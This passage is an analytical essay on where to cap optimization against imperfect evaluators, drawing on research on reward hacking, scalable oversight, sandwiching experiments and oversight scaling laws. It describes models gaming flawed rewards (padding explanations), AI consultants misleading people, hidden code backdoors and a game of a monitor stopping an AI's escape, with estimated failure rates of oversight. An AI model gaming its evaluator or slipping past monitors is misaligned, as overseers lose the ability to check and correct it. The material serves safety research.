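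Some evidence suggests the loss would be smaller than people fear. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones closely. They learn from the outputs of American models, copy methods others have proved, and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, likewise expect American limits to slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

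ChinaTalk's analysis distinguishes limits on development from delays in release. Restricting computing power or the use of AI in AI research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying the release of finished models would probably preserve the lead, since Chinese developers would also wait longer to learn from them. Because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last, a laboratory that gives up a large share of its computing power loses less capability than that share suggests.

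These estimates apply to a leader whose rivals learn by following it. They are less reassuring for an American company whose closest competitor is another American company with comparable models and its own research. A company in that position is best protected by a limit that its competitors also observe.

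## Whether the cap can be located

Companies that agree to observe a cap still have to decide where to put it. A short argument suggests that they can't:

1. The right cap is the optimization strength at which a stronger evaluator's score would peak.
2. No evaluator is stronger than the best one available.
3. So nobody can observe the peak.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the same difficulty for scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems that outperform their supervisors. Scalable oversight is by definition meant for tasks that people struggle to judge, so people also struggle to verify that a method of supervision works.

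The conclusion follows from the premises, but people can often infer what they can't observe. Engineers can estimate the load that would collapse a bridge without collapsing it, because they have broken many beams and understand how beams fail. To estimate a cap this way, developers would need experience with weaker evaluators, a theory of how evaluators fail, or some sign of failure that doesn't depend on an evaluator. They would also have to decide what they are estimating, since the argument defines the cap by the verdict of an evaluator that doesn't exist.

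### Two systems with the same training record

Suppose that x is optimization strength and that the evaluator's score is 1 − e^(−x), which rises quickly at first and then levels off. Each unit of optimization also does an amount of harm c that the evaluator overlooks. Real quality is then

J = 1 − e^(−x) − cx

As x grows, J changes at a rate of e^(−x) − c, so it peaks at x = −ln c. The table compares a system with little hidden harm to one with much more:

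| | c = 0.08 | c = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | x = 2.53 | x = 0.80 |
| Real quality at x = 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Real quality at x = 2.53 | 0.72 | −0.22 |

At x = 2.53 the evaluator awards 0.92 in both cases. Developers who believe c is 0.08 when it is 0.45 stop there and get −0.22, which is worse than no optimization, although they could have had 0.19. Developers who make the opposite mistake stop at x = 0.80 and get 0.49 out of a possible 0.72. The training record is identical for both systems, so the developers need other evidence about c.

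### Three readings of the cap

On one reading, the cap is the peak under a possible future evaluator, such as a statistician the developers hire next year. The cap is then a forecast, which developers may eventually be able to check by saving copies of the model at several optimization strengths and having the new evaluator grade them all. But the result would depend on who the evaluator is, because two equally well-informed evaluators could disagree about what makes a report good.

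The cap can also be defined without a future evaluator, as the point where reasonable ways of extending people's present judgement begin to conflict. Steiner's "Relative Goodhart" compares several such extensions. Suppose the two values of c in the example represent two of them. Below x = 0.80, further optimization helps under both. Between 0.80 and 2.53 they conflict, and above 2.53 further optimization does harm under both. The cap is then 0.80, regardless of which extension, if either, is right.

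Developers can also put the cap at the edge of the cases on which someone has tested the evaluator. They can find this edge today, but it moves whenever they run more tests, and real quality may peak well before or after it. The edge can also be hard to see in a sample of ordinary outputs. In a synthetic experiment in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, the proxy agreed with the true score on all but the top-scoring 5% of 60,000 responses, which it ranked in reverse order. From about 50 candidates on, a softer selection rule that the researchers had tuned with true scores scored about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n selection.

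If people's objectives are partly indeterminate, there may be no fact about which extension is right, and so no single peak. The cap is then less precise, but it still exists. In the example, people can reasonably defend any stopping point from 0.80 to 2.53, but any point beyond 2.53 is too far on either extension.

How wide the range is depends on the task. In the comments on Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, a 2021 post that proposed practising oversight on existing AI systems, one person pointed out that people largely agree on how to judge medical advice, but not on what would make an AI's behaviour good in general. Another thought the values that matter most for avoiding disaster are too obvious for people to mention, such as not giving users a heart attack so that they fall onto the positive-feedback button. If that is right, reasonable extensions will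 differ on many things but agree on the worst outcomes.

### Curves without a single peak

So far we have assumed that real quality rises to one peak and then falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes four possible patterns. Rank the reference policy's outputs by proxy score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest, and consider how the true score changes with u. The paper sorts cases by whether the true score is rising or falling at each end of this ranking. The following table gives a simple example of each pattern, with the average true score under best-of-n selection:

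| Pattern | True score at rank u | 1 candidate | 4 | 16 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | u | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Immediate decline | 1 − u | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Rise, then decline | u − u¹⁰ | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Decline, then recovery | 1 − u + u¹⁰ | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

The average proxy rank of the selected output is n/(n + 1) in all four cases, so it rises from 0.50 to 0.99 whether the system is getting better or worse. Any cap sacrifices quality if the system improves steadily, and the only safe cap is no optimization if it declines immediately. The theorem that Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law doesn't rule out immediate decline, because it guarantees a safe positive strength only for some proxy, which may not be the one developers have.

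Decline followed by recovery is the most awkward pattern for a cautious developer. In the table, stopping at four candidates gives a worse result than either no selection or a hundred candidates. A developer would need a stronger evaluator to see that continuing would eventually improve the result. Otherwise they would have no good reason to continue past a decline, even if they somehow noticed it.

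The true score can have more than one turning point under best-of-n selection, although the paper's main theorem says it has at most one. Suppose the true score at rank u is u − 1.776u² + 0.924u³. Its average is 0.139 with one candidate, rises to 0.148 with two, falls to 0.140 with ten, and then climbs back towards 0.148. Under the paper's classification, this would be steady improvement. The proof wrongly applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. The dip in this example is shallow, but developers who have found one turning point can't assume that there are no others.

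The paper also provides a method for finding the peak, which is to solve for the n at which the average true score's rate of change is zero. The rate is also zero at the bottom of a dip, so developers have to check which one they have found. They also need true scores for a sample of outputs. The paper suggests getting these from a more expensive judge, which is sensible when one exists.

Whether training against a flawed evaluator does harm can depend on the type of flaw. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model to explain decisions by citing the features that determined them, in a setting where a program could compute the exact reward. Training on the exact reward raised the true score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. The researchers also trained against deliberately flawed versions of the reward. One version checked whether the cited features were sufficient to determine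 the decision, but not whether all of them were necessary. The model learned to pad its explanations, for example by citing eight features when three were enough. The score under the flawed reward reached 0.940, while the true score fell to 0.667. Another type of flaw did no harm, and the proxy scores did not show which flaws were harmful.

### Sandwiching experiments

Cotra's post proposed a type of experiment now known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only judge the result at the end. This puts the ordinary people in the position everyone will be in when no stronger evaluator exists, except that the experts can reveal their mistakes. Researchers can also create weak evaluators, as one commenter suggested,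 by giving capable people too little time or withholding relevant facts.

To locate a cap this way, researchers would train a model against the weak evaluators' ratings and have the experts identify when during training real quality peaked. They would repeat this with many pairs of weak and strong evaluators, looking for a rule that predicts the peak from information the weak evaluators had. Developers could then apply that rule to the best evaluator available. This assumes that the best evaluator fails in the same way as weaker ones, which nobody can test without a better evaluator.

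In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first sandwiching experiment. Participants answered difficult exam questions, or questions about a long story that they had only five minutes to read, while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. They beat the assistant by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36 points. The experiment was small, with 100 questions and usable data from four participants per task. The researchers excluded one person from each group for doing too well without help. The person excluded from the exam group had answered 84% of the questions correctly, while the others averaged 57%. The researchers also left the model unchanged, so the results don't show how reliable the participants' judgement would have been if a model had been training against it.

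Later work casts doubt on how far these results extend. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the assistant were less likely to be right. Some of the improvement may have come from people simply answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the assistant. This strategy works only as long as people know things the model doesn't, which they do less often as models improve.

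Recchia and colleagues also ran two studies in which participants knew that the AI system was usually but not always right. In one, 192 people answered questions on which GPT-4 was 75% accurate. Showing them arguments for both answers helped when GPT-4 was wrong, but not overall. In the other, online research made people more confident in the system's answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also cite earlier work in which an AI consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. The stronger the consultant was, the more often people agreed with it and the less accurate they became. A rule derived from today's pairs of evaluators might therefore set the cap too high for stronger models.

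A commenter on Cotra's post made a similar point about contracts. A business owner knows what they want but not the law, and their lawyer doesn't know exactly what they want. The commenter expects an owner with legal training to end up with a much better contract, and thinks centuries of practice have not eliminated this difference.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses sandwiching, applying it to software requirements and measuring success by how closely non-expert supervision approaches expert supervision. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, so the evidence comes from experiments.

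### What predicts the peak

An evaluator's accuracy on ordinary outputs poorly predicts the peak reached by models trained against it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate than judges that answered directly, but models trained against the reasoning judges reached a lower peak in seven of eight matched settings. With judges of 4 billion parameters, the peaks were 803 for the reasoning judge and 961 for the direct judge. The gold evaluator also answered directly, so it may have favoured models trained against direct judges. A limited check with a different gold evaluator was inconclusive.

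Another approach might be to extrapolate from the size of the capability gap. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an often more capable opponent. They rated the players with Elo scores, a chess rating system in which a player with a 400-point lead wins about 91% of the time. They then fitted lines relating skill at each game to a model's general capability.

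In the game Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge chooses between two opposing arguments. In Backdoor Code, an auditor looks for a flaw that another model has hidden in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to prevent a fictional AI from escaping. Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the opponent's general capability were 400 points above the overseer's:

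| Game | Overseer's skill as capability rises | Opponent's skill as capability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is hardly better than those for the other games, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. The estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Nested oversight helps when the game favours the overseer. Suppose overseers have a 600-point advantage over opponents of equal capability, and skill rises one point for each point of capability. An overseer facing an opponent 1,000 points more capable is 400 points behind and wins 9% of the time. If five overseers each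 supervise a model only 200 points more capable, each is 400 points ahead and wins 91% of the time, and all five succeed 62% of the time.

The same arithmetic could limit how much more capable the next model may be. An overseer needs a lead of about 510 points to win 95% of the time. If the overseer leads the current model by 600 points, the next model could be at most 90 points more capable. A 99% success rate would require a lead of about 800 points, so no increase would be acceptable.

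This calculation limits a model's capability, not how hard it optimizes. It also assumes that the fitted lines continue into a range where nobody has tested them. In the experiments, the researchers knew who had won, but if the best auditor in the world misses a hidden flaw in a program, the program appears clean and nobody can tell whether the lines still hold.

### Forecasting from a small step

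Developers can instead measure what a little optimization does and project the curve forward. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, forecast the gain in human ratings before any optimization takes place. If d is the KL divergence from the reference policy, the forecast is

gain = A√d + Bd

The coefficient A depends on the covariance between the proxy score and the human ratings, and B depends on how that relationship changes among high-scoring outputs. Choi and colleagues used a dataset in which several people had rated each item. They estimated both coefficients from 30% of the items and tested the forecast on the rest. At d = 0.10, the gain on a set of summaries averaged 0.215, and the forecast was off by 0.017 on average. On translations, the gain was 0.852 and the error was 0.085.

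These forecasts are accurate but cover very little optimization. Choi and colleagues checked them mainly up to 0.10 nats of KL divergence, while choosing the better of two candidates typically takes 0.19 nats. Of the 2,101 best-of-n results they examined, only four fell within the checked range. In a small training run, the model gained about half as much as an ideal optimizer would have at the same KL divergence.

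If B is negative, the formula peaks at d = (A/2B)². Choi and colleagues warn against treating this peak as the cap, because a negative B indicates that gains are starting to level off, not that quality will eventually fall. The peak's location would also be very uncertain. With A = 1 and B = −0.25, the peak is at 4 nats, but if B might be anything from −0.5 to 0, it could be anywhere from 1 nat to infinity. In Choi and colleagues' results, between 25% and 53% of the uncertainty intervals for B included zero, depending on the dataset.

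Measurements near the start also can't reveal harm that begins later. In the example with two systems, real quality initially rises at a rate of 1 − c, so a stronger evaluator could work out c from lightly optimized outputs. The evaluator can do this because the harm grows steadily from the beginning. If the harm began only at x = 1, outputs from weaker optimization wouldn't show it.

Choi and colleagues therefore recommend a cap within the tested range. Developers choose a minimum useful gain, then set the cap at the largest tested distance up to which the forecast's lower confidence limit stays above that minimum. The researchers have not validated the reliability of this confidence limit. Having people rate 300 items a second time requires only 300 extra judgements, but the method treats the average human rating as the truth, so it can't detect a mistake that most raters make.

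### Signals from models and specialists

A model's internal workings might reveal where quality stops improving, even if its outputs don't. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied hidden states, the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. In the deeper layers, these were more similar for two responses with the same human preference label than for two with different labels. They gave the hidden states to the reward model and kept updating that model during training, which raised win rates on a chatbot benchmark by 5 to 8 points.

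This is evidence that hidden states contain information about human preferences on responses that people have labelled. Using hidden states to set a cap assumes that this connection also holds for responses that people can't judge. The updates don't help with that, because they use no new human labels. They train the reward model to prefer the response it already scored highest to the one it scored lowest, so a reward model that overrates overconfident reports would come to overrate them even more.

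Disagreement between models is more useful if the cap is defined as the point where reasonable judgements diverge. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested whether one model's disagreement with another's answer indicates an error. On a broad set of exam questions, models of the same size but from different families detected errors as well as much stronger models, but on trivia questions the stronger models did better. Developers could track such disagreement as they optimize harder and stop when it starts to rise. This works only if at least one model doesn't share the error, and a hard search favours the errors that all of them share. Asking a single evaluator how confident it is would be even less reliable, since evaluators are often overconfident.

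People can sometimes combine partial knowledge into a stronger evaluator. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers questions that span several fields, so that no specialist knows the answer but each can rule out some options. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart condition without knowing what it is. Suppose each question has four options and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When a model answers incorrectly, the specialist has a one-in-three chance of ruling out its answer. If specialists rule out the model's answer on 10% of questions, the model is wrong on about 30%.

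With this method, developers could estimate accuracy at several optimization strengths and look for the peak, even though nobody can answer the questions. But the specialists together are then the best available evaluator. If they all wrongly accept the same answer, or if their choice of what to rule out isn't random, the estimate will be wrong and nobody will be able to tell.

### Waiting for real-world outcomes

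Real-world outcomes don't depend on anyone's judgement in advance, but they take time to arrive. Suppose c is 0.45, developers raise x by 0.1 a month, and the results of each change appear ten months later. By the time they see quality peak at x = 0.80, they have reached x = 1.80, where quality has fallen from 0.19 to 0.02.

How often evaluation scores arrive also matters. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, stopping after two consecutive falls in the score saved 24% of the planned computing when scores arrived after every 5% of a run. When they arrived after every 30%, the rule saved less than 1%, because most of the run was over before it could trigger a stop.

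Developers could avoid this problem by optimizing in stages and waiting for the outcomes of each stage before starting the next. This is slow, and it assumes that the damage is reversible and that the outcomes they measure include it. For example, a misleading report may cause a government to adopt a bad policy whose effects nobody traces back to the report.

Past outcomes can still help to set later caps. If outcomes from last year's system peaked at a certain optimization strength, developers can use that strength as a starting point for this year's cap. But a new system may exploit different weaknesses, so the old peak is only indirect evidence of where the new one will be.

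### Erring low

Since all these estimates may be wrong, developers can add a safety margin. In the example, developers who estimate a peak of 2.53 might stop at half that, 1.26. If c is 0.08, as they estimated, they get 0.62 instead of 0.72, a loss of 0.10. If c is really 0.45, they get 0.15 instead of −0.22, a gain of 0.37.

Stopping too early can lose more quality than stopping too late. With c = 0.08, stopping one unit before the peak loses 0.06, while stopping one unit after it loses only 0.03. The better argument for erring low is that the loss is limited. If quality rises steadily up to the peak, developers who stop too early lose at most the improvement they could have had, whereas those who go past the peak can keep losing quality for as long as they continue.

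Uncertainty about c is a reason to stop earlier. If the two values are equally likely, average quality depends on the average harm, 0.265, and is highest at x = 1.33, below the midpoint of the two peaks. Stopping there gives an average quality of 0.38, compared with 0.34 at x = 0.80 and 0.25 at x = 2.53. Developers who want only improvements that both extensions of their judgement endorse should still stop at x = 0.80 and accept the slightly lower average.

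Using a fixed margin also requires assuming that the evaluator's hidden errors at the untested top level aren't large enough to put the real peak below the cap. If c is greater than 1, real quality falls from the start and only a cap of zero is safe. If quality declines and then recovers, a low cap may leave the system in the dip. A margin in nats that protected one system may not protect another, because a greater maximum distance from the reference policy doesn't always mean greater vulnerability, as Wahi shows. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule has a built-in margin based on the angle θ, but someone has to estimate θ.

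The size of the margin depends most on outcomes that are unlikely but very bad. Suppose developers add a 1% chance that c is 50 to the two equally likely values. The average harm rises to 0.76 per unit, and the best stopping point drops from 1.33 to 0.27. If the chance is 2%, the average harm exceeds 1 and they shouldn't optimize at all. Whether to optimize therefore depends on whether the chance is 1% or 2%, and developers can't tell which it is from the training record.
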